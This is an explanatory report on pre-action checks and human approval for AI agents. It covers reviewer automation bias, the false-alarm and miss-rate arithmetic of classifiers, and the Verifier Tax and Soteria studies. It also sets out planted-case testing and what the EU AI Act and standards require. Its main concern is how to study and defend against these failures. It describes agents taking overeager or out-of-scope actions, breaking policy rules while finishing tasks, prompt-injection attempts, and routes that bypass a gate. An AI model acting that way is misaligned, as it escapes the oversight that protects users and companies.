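Making reviewers wait before they approve an action does not make up for an approval request that contains nothing worth reading. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. One attempt made people respond more slowly, which didn't help. The only method that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

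Incentives may help more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. A company can apply this by giving reviewers credit for justified refusals and not judging them on how many requests they clear. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. A user with a deadline has a reason to approve the agent's actions. For serious actions, the reviewer should be someone else, with the authority to refuse even when that delays the work. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody appears to have tested it on agents.

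Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to notice their own fatigue. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5% during a session, which is a good reason to rotate. But even fresh testers missed 83%, so rotation can't make up for a prompt that people don't read. A new reviewer also knows less about the task, so it becomes more important for the screen to show the relevant history. The case for training is weaker, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

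### Whether a second reviewer helps

An agent's most serious actions could require approval from two people, just as banks require two signatures on large transfers. This doubles the labour, and if the prompt is bad, the second reviewer will probably miss most of the dangerous requests that the first one missed. If each reviewer misses a share m of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, both miss a share m². With the consequence screen, m was 24.2%, so two reviewers would miss about 6%. With prompts like those in Anthropic's experiment, m was 86.4%, so two reviewers would still miss about 75%.

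It is also hard to make reviewers' errors independent. Suppose a fifth of dangerous requests look harmless on the screen, so that everyone approves them, and each reviewer misses 5% of the rest. One reviewer then misses 24% of dangerous requests, and two miss 20.2%, because both see the same misleading screen. Requiring a second approval also blocks more legitimate work. If either reviewer can refuse a request, and each independently refuses 14.2% of harmless ones, together they refuse 26%.

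The experiments on rare targets point in both directions. In the seven attempts mentioned above, having two people search together didn't reduce misses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, on the other hand, reports that double reading by two observers did so in a laboratory task with mammograms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested another remedy for breast screening, which was to insert extra cases to keep readers alert, and found that it was no more sensitive than double screening. (Planted cases are still useful for measuring how many dangerous requests reviewers miss.)

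One likely reason for the conflict is that some pairs search together while others judge separately. People who search together may rely on each other, which separate readers can't do. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. The available studies don't settle whether reliance on a partner explains the difference, and none of them involved approving an agent's actions.

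In the safest version of the rule, neither reviewer sees the other's decision before making their own, and the second uses a different source of information. If the refund agent asks to send $5,000 to a new account, one employee can compare the request with the order while another phones the customer on the number already on file. The phone call can reveal that a thief changed the account details, which two people reading the same screen would both miss. Checking this way takes too long for routine refunds, so it makes sense only for a handful of actions.

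### Is approval itself the problem?

One view is that human approval has failed as a control and automatic checks should replace it. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default applies this reasoning to everyday coding, and its experiment is the strongest evidence for the view. The psychological research makes the view more plausible because the effects appear in experts too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn.

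The opposing view is that approval steps have failed because they were badly designed, and that better designs have hardly been tried. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers build agents around the agent's own processing and leave users to work out what it means. Akhawe and Felt drew a similar conclusion about browsers and urged security experts not to give up on warnings. The four-screen study also supports this view, since better information more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved.

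But Mitchell and colleagues also argue, drawing on a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, that the more a system does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to step in. This complicates their own case. If it is right, a good screen will help a reviewer who already understands the work, but it won't maintain that understanding. A company would also have to make sure that its reviewers keep doing some of the work themselves.

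The two sides rely on evidence from different conditions. Anthropic tested an ordinary prompt when danger was rare, and the four-screen study tested good prompts when danger was common. No one has tested a good prompt when danger is rare, for example with one harmful request among several hundred. Until someone does, the case for rare, well-informed approval is only promising, though there is a strong case against asking people to approve a stream of routine commands.

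Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, where a person may have information the classifier lacks, such as that a colleague is using the database this afternoon. But even under favourable conditions, the best screen in these studies let through a quarter of harmful requests. Builders should therefore keep the other limits in place after a person approves an action. For instance, the refund agent's daily cap should also apply to approved refunds, so that one careless approval can't cost more than the shop can afford to lose.

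## Measuring what a check catches and what it costs

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, and an automatic checker judges every one. It misses 17% of the dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, the rates that Anthropic published for both stages of auto mode's classifier. On an average day:

- dangerous actions caught: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8
- dangerous actions missed: 10 × 0.17 ≈ 2
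- harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The checker blocks about 48 actions a day, and roughly five in six of them are harmless.

### Why most blocks are false alarms

The share of false blocks depends on how rare danger is as well as on the checker. If M is the miss rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of actions that are dangerous, the share of blocks that are false is

F(1 − p) / (F(1 − p) + (1 − M)p)

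With 100 dangerous actions a day, the same checker would catch 83 and still block 40 harmless ones, so a third of its blocks would be false alarms. With one dangerous action a day, 98% of its blocks would be false alarms. A team that sees mostly false alarms therefore can't conclude that its checker is poor, and it can't predict the share of false alarms from a test in which half the cases are dangerous.

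Reading every action instead, at 33 seconds each, would take about 92 hours a day, or a full working day for 11 or 12 people. Reading only the 48 blocked actions would take about 27 minutes, but nobody would see the one or two dangerous actions the checker let through.

These numbers are illustrative because the rates come from different settings. The 17% comes from 52 overeager actions by a coding agent, the 0.4% from ordinary coding by Anthropic's employees, and the 33 seconds from volunteers judging simulated requests about email, documents and purchasing. The rates also vary by test. On Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones, counting the edits that skip its classifier. The table applies three published pairs of rates to the same 10,000 actions.

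| Source of the rates | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1,978 |

No company's agents would face only ambiguous requests, so the last row is an extreme case. The first two rows show that the stricter setting, which uses the first stage alone, catches about one more dangerous action a day but blocks about 810 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. It may well be worthwhile for payments that nobody can recover, but probably isn't for changes that version control can reverse.

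### How many test cases a claim needs

Nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with any miss rate from roughly 9% to 30%, which in the example means one to three missed actions a day. If the true rate were 9%, nine or more misses would still occur about 4% of the time, and if it were 30%, nine or fewer would occur about 3% of the time. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 calls.

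Suppose the company wants to show that its checker misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. The company needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

About 300 independent trials without a miss support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the checker misses at most 1% of dangerous actions. If the checker misses one case, the company needs about 470 trials in total. A checker that just meets the 1% target would still let through about 36 dangerous actions a year.

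At 10 a day, 300 real cases take a month to occur, and someone would have to spend about 2,750 hours reading 300,000 actions to find them all. Anthropic explains that its own set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label the attempt.

#### Why repeats don't count

Running one scenario 300 times shows how consistently a checker handles that scenario, but reveals little about the scenarios nobody tried. If the scenario involves a certain kind of deletion, for example, the checker will probably either recognise it on every run or miss it on every run.

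For example, none of the 720 prompt-injection attempts that Trajectory Labs made for Anthropic succeeded against Claude models with auto mode, but they covered only 72 scenarios. If all 720 were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten repeats of a scenario always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%. A common rough adjustment for cases in between is

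effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of repeats per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent trials, and the limit is about 2.3%.

Slightly different versions of one scenario are not independent tests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested its monitor on 120 violations, but these were five scripted variants of each of 24 attacks, and the paper warns against treating the variants as independent.

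Althoubi shows how to report such data properly. His shell verifier's 198 false alarms came from only 95 of the 482 tools, because an option missing from a tool's list causes a false alarm whenever a command uses it. He therefore resampled whole tools instead of single commands, which gave an interval of 7.8% to 12.2% for the false-alarm rate. Treating the commands as independent would have given about 8.7% to 11.3%, which is too narrow.

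### When blocking actions doesn't produce safe work

A low miss rate doesn't guarantee that agents finish their work within the rules. The best-known evidence is the Verifier Tax study, in which Sah and colleagues ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. They compared an agent that acted unchecked with two versions that planned first and submitted each action to a verifier. In one of these two versions, the verifier also had the company's policy. They ran each combination of model, task and version three times, for 2,970 runs in all.

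As mentioned earlier, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet the safe success rate stayed under 5% in most settings. This table compares the unchecked agent with the version whose verifier had the policy:

| Model and tasks | Completed correctly | Completed correctly with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
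| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The safe success rate was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one didn't raise it much. GPT-OSS-20B still broke a rule in nearly all the tasks it completed, because the verifier didn't stop it from breaking other rules, mostly about where its information had to come from. The same model served as both agent and verifier, so the two probably tended to miss similar problems.

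The 94% is hard to interpret. It is the highest figure, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and the paper defines it as a share of proposed actions in one place and a share of runs in another. With the verifier, 20.9% of runs in that setting reached the correct result while breaking a rule, almost the same as the 21.2% without it. Either a single missed action was enough to spoil most runs, or the verifier and the final audit counted different things as violations.

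Refusals alone seem to have done limited damage. With a verifier, the agent reached the correct result in 21.3% of runs with no refusal or tool error, 18.7% of runs with only refusals and 7.7% of runs with both, though the tasks in these groups may also differ in difficulty. Safe recovery was rarer. After refusals on safety grounds, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 8 of 25 airline cases and none of 3 retail cases. Allowing more attempts probably wouldn't have helped, because when the verifier refused three proposals in a row, the reason was the same each time.

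Later systems give the agent more help after a refusal. Soteria, by He and colleagues, shows the agent the remaining steps of a verified plan. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 90.4% of retail tasks without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which generates a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. These systems used much stronger models than Sah and colleagues did, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the recovery method.

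*Shall We Approve?* presents Caper, a system that undoes a blocked command and tells the agent why. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. But the share of tasks that the agent completed or declined without harm was no higher than with no approval step. On a second benchmark, where harmful code was hidden inside ordinary project tools, the agent safely completed more of the dangerous tasks with Caper than with any other system tested.

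### What a check costs

A check costs more than the time it takes to return a verdict. The table gives measured values for five kinds of cost.

| Cost | Measured values |
|---|---|
| Delay | 2.55 ms for Althoubi's shell verifier; 24 ms for the monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*; 0.4 to 2.7 s per turn for Soteria's planning |
| Computing | 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text processed in the Verifier Tax study; $0.80 instead of $0.32 per airline task for Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6 |
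| People's time | 33 s per request with the consequence screen |
| Writing and maintaining rules | A few hours of manual checking per benchmark for Soteria |
| Lost task success | 4 of every 120 harmless runs for the same monitor when it blocked actions |

#### Delay and computing

The table gives typical delays, but a slow first check can matter more to a user. Althoubi's verifier has to read a tool's help pages the first time it checks that tool, which took 2.85 seconds or less in 95% of cases. For the company in the example, 24 milliseconds per action adds up to four minutes of waiting a day across all its agents. Two seconds per action would add more than five and a half hours.

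Many developers do not publish how much delay their checks add. Dantas and colleagues compared six systems that enforce rules while an agent runs and found a delay in milliseconds reported for only one. None of the 38 studies they surveyed measured the effect on the time to finish a whole task. Anthropic does not give the classifier's delay in either of its two accounts of auto mode, saying only that the classifier uses "a small number of extra tokens" per tool call (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes and that developers pay for).

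The increase in token use in the Verifier Tax study includes a planning step, so the verifier alone added fewer tokens than the table shows. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from 32,500 tokens per run to 90,100. Long runs use far more tokens because every retry adds to the text the model must reread. With GLM-4-9B, one run in 20 used more than about 300,000 tokens in both domains.

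#### People and rules

The 33 seconds covers only the decision, not the time it takes to find out what happened after a refusal or to label past actions so that the company can measure its error rates. The few hours for Soteria were also spent only once, on a fixed benchmark. Keeping such rules correct as a company's tools and policies change may take the most work over several years, but nobody appears to have published how much.

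#### Lost work

Small false-alarm rates add up over a long task. At 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic says a false block usually leads to only one retry because the agent finds another way. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were mistaken.

A check blocks more harmless work when it lacks information. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* blocks an action if it can't trace where the data came from. With complete records, it cut unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs for one agent, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. With partial records, completed harmless runs fell to 92 of 120. A company that connects its gate to only some of its systems should expect a similar loss.

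#### Whether it is worth it

The company can combine these costs with the error rates. If each automatic check costs a fifth of a cent and each false block costs 50 cents in retries and delay, the day's 10,000 checks cost $20 and the 40 false blocks cost another $20. Because the checker catches 8.3 dangerous actions, it pays for itself if the average dangerous action would do more than about $5 of damage. Having people read everything at $40 an hour would cost about $3,700 a day. Even if they caught all 10 dangerous actions, the average one would have to do about $370 of damage to justify the expense. Averages can mislead when one action in a thousand could destroy a database, so the company should do this calculation separately for each class of action.

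### How strong the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine of the field's main claims using GRADE, a system from medicine for rating confidence in a body of evidence. Seven got the lowest rating, Very Low, and none got the highest, High. A Very Low rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one.

The two claims rated Moderate are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that models write formally valid temporal rules more than 90% of the time. The claims rated Very Low include the figures on how often models preserve the meaning of planning problems when translating them, the 100% compliance that some run-time monitors achieved, and the verifier tax.

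Each claim's rating started at High and dropped one level for each kind of weakness. Most of the seven claims rest on a single study. The tests took place in narrow or simulated settings that may not resemble real work. Many studies had limitations such as a single family of models, unreleased code or no measure of variation in results. The verifier-tax claim dropped three levels because it rests on one study, that study used one benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues found no confidence interval for its main figures.

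The grading also has weaknesses. One of those three deductions is debatable, because Sah and colleagues do report how much the safe success rate (SSR) varied between runs. Dantas and colleagues also word the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but the study's SSR stayed the same or rose slightly in every comparison in the table above. Their main search ended in May 2026, before He and colleagues published Soteria. When Dantas and colleagues repeated the search in September, it returned only 13 of their 38 studies, along with 10 earlier ones that they had missed and that all three reviewers judged eligible.

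A Very Low rating means that a builder can't assume a published miss rate will hold for a different agent with different tools and users. The claim may still be true, and the check may still work.

### Testing a check that is in use

The company in the example therefore has to measure its own check. Waiting for real failures is slow and dangerous, so the most useful method is to plant dangerous cases that are set up so they can't take effect.

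Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener flags it. The screener then learns that the weapon wasn't real. This measures misses during normal work, when the screener is as tired and busy as usual.

For the refund agent, a planted case might be a $900 refund on a $90 order. Test software adds it to the queue of real requests, unmarked as a test to the checker or reviewer. A separate component at the payment system identifies the test and blocks the payment, whatever the checker or reviewer decides. This block must not depend on the gate, because the test is partly meant to find faults in the gate. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoided the risk of running a planted action by changing only the text of the prompt.

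A company can test an automatic checker offline on thousands of cases, but a planted case in the live system also tests the parts around the checker. The checker may give the right verdict while the gate reads the wrong order record, or the agent may have a second route to the payment system that bypasses the gate.

Planted cases have to be rare when a person is the checker, because people catch more dangerous items when such items are common. But at two planted cases a working day, reaching 300 takes 150 working days. Sharing the cases among several reviewers is faster, but it measures the team's average, which could hide one person who approves everything.

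#### Harmless twins and held-out cases

Every test also needs harmless cases to measure false alarms. *Shall We Approve?* paired each dangerous task with a harmless version that had the same request and command but ran a harmless program, so blocking the harmless version was always a false alarm. Checkers that read only the text blocked both versions, so some of their apparent success came from a general tendency to block.

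Once a builder has changed the rules in response to a test case, that case can't show how the check will handle new ones, so some cases must stay hidden from whoever adjusts the check. When Apollo Research retested auto mode's strengthened classifier on attacks hidden from Anthropic, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

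#### Retesting after an update

Apollo's result also shows why a retest should include attacks that the checker used to catch. Suppose a checker misses 36 of 300 attacks before an update. If the update has the same effect, the checker will catch about 18 of those 36 but miss about 5 that it used to catch. Total misses fall to about 23, but one of the new misses may be the company's most serious risk.

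Deterioration is also hard to detect with a small test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, the company would need about 200 separate cases for each version. It would need fewer cases if it ran both versions on the same ones, because it could then look only at the verdicts that changed.

#### Approval times and rejection rates

Approval logs are easier to collect than planted cases. If reviewers approve requests in two seconds when the screen takes half a minute to read, they aren't reading it. A slow approval is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, since they may have been away from the desk. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous, since even a perfect reviewer rejects very little when dangerous requests are rare. Confirming that an approval step works therefore requires planted cases, although logs can be enough to show that it has stopped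 working.

### A reliability profile for financial agents

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a way for banks and similar firms to record such evidence. Their working draft describes a profile for each agent in use, which makes one claim that a test could disprove: the agent works reliably within stated limits. The profile states four limits:

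- how much the agent does without a person
- the setting it works in, such as a type of customer and a country
- which classes of action it may and may not take
- which controls contain it

The first limit depends on what people do in practice. An agent belongs in tier T2 if a person approves every important action, and in T3 if it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. If the approval logs show that people accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as T3, regardless of its settings. The evidence for T2 includes approval times, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and how many planted errors they catch.

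The profile also sets minimum results. If the agent fails a critical one, the firm cannot issue the profile, even if the agent's average performance is high. Thousands of correct account lookups therefore cannot offset one forbidden transfer.

Each of the four limits then gets a level of assurance. At Level 1, the firm has compiled the claim from its own documents and settings. At Level 2, the firm has tested the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor has done so. The profile's overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has tested an agent's controls but the firm has only described the environment the agent works in, the whole profile is Level 1.

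A profile expires after a set period, or earlier if one of the changes it lists occurs, such as a new model that could alter tested behaviour, the addition of a more consequential class of action or the removal of a critical control. For example, the refund agent's profile would no longer apply if the agent gained a tool for deleting accounts.

The profile records whether the stated controls exist and work, but the firm and its regulators choose the controls. A firm could therefore hold a valid profile for an agent with weak controls if it described them accurately. Hsu and colleagues also ask for repeated runs, because the same agent may respond differently to the same task. The firm would still need many different scenarios to support a claim of a low miss rate, so a reader of the profile should check the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs.

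## What laws and standards require now, and why they ask for so little

Companies that check their agents' actions before those actions run mostly do so by choice. The European Union's AI Act is the main binding text among the best-known AI laws and standards. It requires confirmation before an action only when a system has identified a person from biometric data such as a face. Several newer texts recommend far more for agents, but companies are not legally required to follow them.

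### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its detailed safety duties on "high-risk" systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category for agents. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers both an agent that asks for confirmation at every step and one that never asks. An agent's duties therefore depend on what people use it for.

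Under their classification, a customer service agent that issues refunds is not high-risk unless it plays a part in decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that writes and deploys code is not high-risk either. For both, the Act mainly requires transparency, such as telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system. The online shop could let its refund agent delete accounts without any check and still comply with the Act, although data protection law would require it to keep customers' data safe. Agents that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

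A provider, the company that supplies an AI system, can't keep it out of the high-risk category by adding a human approval step. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the guidelines describe human involvement as a condition for complying with the rules. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans separate ones on how to meet the requirements.

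The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date gets a grace period, which ends if its design changes significantly. A company might therefore lose the grace period if it gives its agent powerful new tools.

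Three articles are relevant to checking an agent's actions before they run. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life, including by reducing foreseeable risks through design as far as technically feasible. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to change how the system behaves. Neither mentions a gate or an approval step, though Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to doing so.

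### Would a prompt that people approve 97% of the time satisfy Article 14?

A recruitment agent might rank applicants and write rejection emails, sending each one only if a recruiter approves it. In this example, recruiters approve 97% of the emails, the same share as for Claude Code's permission prompts.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. The oversight measures must also match its risks, its autonomy and its context. The article then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could cover the whole list cheaply:

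| What the recruiter must be able to do | What the provider could supply |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | A manual and an activity log |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the manual |
| Interpret the output correctly | The applicant's score and the main reasons for it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A "reject" button |
| Interrupt the system | A "stop" button |

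A system can meet all of these requirements even if nobody reads its prompts, because the list covers what recruiters are able to do and sets no minimum for how many mistakes they must catch.

As with Claude Code's prompts, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers catch mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 proposed rejections are mistaken, the recruiters' 30 refusals could catch up to 60% of the mistakes, or about 3% if they refuse at random. Only a test with known mistakes can tell these cases apart.

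#### If a test shows that reviewers miss most mistakes

The provider might run such a test and find that recruiters catch one mistake in seven, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, and on that reading the prompt would be hard to defend. They also argue that a provider that never finds out whether its warnings about automation bias work would make the requirement of effective oversight meaningless.

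The provider could reply that the article obliges it to enable oversight, and that it has supplied every item on the list. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely a requirement to notify users. Laux and Ruschemeier's own reading seems better, because otherwise the word "effectively" would add nothing to the list. But the duties aren't yet in force, so no court can have applied them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

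A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach. One bad approval rarely shows automation bias, because even attentive people make mistakes. Recreating the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. A log full of two-second approvals would be useful evidence.

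Another obstacle is that people may disagree about which decisions were mistakes. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a provider treats its system as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the provider's test. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds. Many agent actions are easier to judge. For example, deleting the wrong applicant's file is clearly a mistake.

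Responsibility is also divided between the provider, which designs the prompt, and the employer (the "deployer" in the Act), which decides how many prompts each recruiter has to answer. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it implies a duty to address any causes of it within the employer's control. On that view, an employer that sends one recruiter 500 prompts a day could be in breach even if the prompts are very well designed.

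#### If there is no prompt at all

The provider might even remove the prompt. Article 14 requires that people be able to override or reverse an output and stop the system, and a recruiter can do both after the agent has acted. For example, the recruiter could read the log every evening and write to anyone the agent had rejected by mistake.

This defence is weaker for irreversible actions. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to "prevent or minimise" risks, and a stop button does neither once the agent has deleted the only copy of the applicants' files. A regulator could reasonably conclude that oversight that matches that risk has to come before the deletion, but it would have to infer this from general wording, whereas the same article contains an explicit rule for another use.

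That rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises a face in a crowd. It requires that "no action or decision is taken" on the basis of an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. EU legislators wrote a check before action into law for this use only. A provider's lawyer would cite this as a sign that Article 14 requires no such check elsewhere.

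### The European standards that will fill in the details

Harmonised standards turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. Providers don't have to follow them, but once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Most providers will therefore probably design their oversight around the standard.

In January 2026, a single draft standard covered human oversight, logging and transparency, according to Nannini and colleagues. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October, according to the German standards body DIN. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

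The headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divide oversight measures into three categories. With retrospective review, a recruiter would look at rejections after the agent had sent them. With alert-triggered intervention, the system would notify the recruiter when something looked unusual. With continuous monitoring, the recruiter would watch the agent work. Prior approval has no category of its own, and only the heading "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" clearly concerns it. That heading is in the part on biometric identification and follows the Act's exception.

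These categories suit a system whose mistakes people can notice and correct much better than they suit an agent that can delete a database in seconds. Headings alone don't establish what a clause requires, though, and an alert could pause an action until somebody responds. The draft has one clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible and another on how quickly people must be able to react. For a fast agent, both raise the question of whether the action should wait.

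The draft also separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it. If the final clause requires a test with known errors, the provider of the recruitment agent would have to find out how many mistaken rejections its prompt lets through, which would go well beyond the warning in the manual. It would also partly meet Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal that the standards refer to current research on automation bias.

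The draft standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, may support gates more than the one on oversight does. Nannini and colleagues report that it flags agents' open-ended execution of code as a risk. They expect it to cover where a system enforces limits on an agent's privileges, and argue that enforcement should happen outside the language model. Such a limit is a simple gate, since the agent can't remove it by misreading an instruction. The draft on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. It requires providers to consider a system's autonomy when they identify its risks.

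These standards are late. To speed them up, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a delayed draft if the vote after public comment is positive. They will deal with the comments in the next version, so someone who asked this autumn for a rule on prior approval may have to wait for the second edition.

Until then, providers can consult guidance such as the handbook on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, an international text that will also offer guidance, as its title indicates. The draft's comment period closed in February 2026.

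### What the voluntary texts recommend

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the most detailed of the texts written for agents. The current version, 1.5, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends that organisations define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". Its examples include editing sensitive data, permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. They also include unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work.

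Much of the other advice matches the evidence on what works. The framework recommends limits that software enforces over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may ignore. If the approval system fails or no reviewer is available, the action should not run. Before release, the company should test whether the agent asks for approval when it should. After release, the company should track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how fast they respond. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, so the recruitment agent's 97% approval rate would at least prompt an investigation.

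A company could follow all of this and still have a weak check, because it decides what counts as significant and the framework sets no maximum miss rate. For example, it could require approval for every payment, see that reviewers rarely refuse, give them more training and keep using the same approval process.

Practice varies widely across IMDA's case studies. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month, the company's human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Special hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks any that it doesn't permit.

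The software company Dayos divides its IT support requests into three tiers. An agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos counts everything in the first tier as fully reversible. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential folder and that person reads the files, withdrawing access two weeks later won't undo the disclosure.

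Tencent's coding agent asks for approval before it runs a shell command, but the user's approval can apply permanently to that command or project. The agent asks again if a later command looks suspicious. This reduces prompts but makes safety depend on how well suspicious commands are detected.

The framework doesn't fully resolve the conflict between checking an agent's actions and limiting reviewers' workload. Taken literally, its examples would require a person to approve every email the refund agent sends. Yet the framework also warns that constant human oversight becomes impractical at scale and tires reviewers.

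#### American and international frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and doesn't discuss agents. It recommends that organisations define and document their processes for human oversight, and have a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. A company could meet both recommendations with an off switch and a written process for reviewing the agent's log every three months.

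In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for ways to measure and improve the security of AI agents, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). In February, NIST launched an initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative imposes no duties, but the law firm Pillsbury expects standards of this kind to influence what buyers and financial supervisors ask for.

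NIST also plans "control overlays" for agents. An overlay selects and adapts items from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use. The catalogue already includes a reference monitor that meets Anderson's three requirements, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems include neither. An overlay could therefore specify a gate on agents' actions by selecting controls that have existed for years.

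ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor can certify that a company has assessed its risks, chosen controls and followed its own procedures. The company may leave out a listed control if it explains why. If the company decides in its risk assessment that an agent may send payments unchecked, the missing check doesn't by itself prevent certification.

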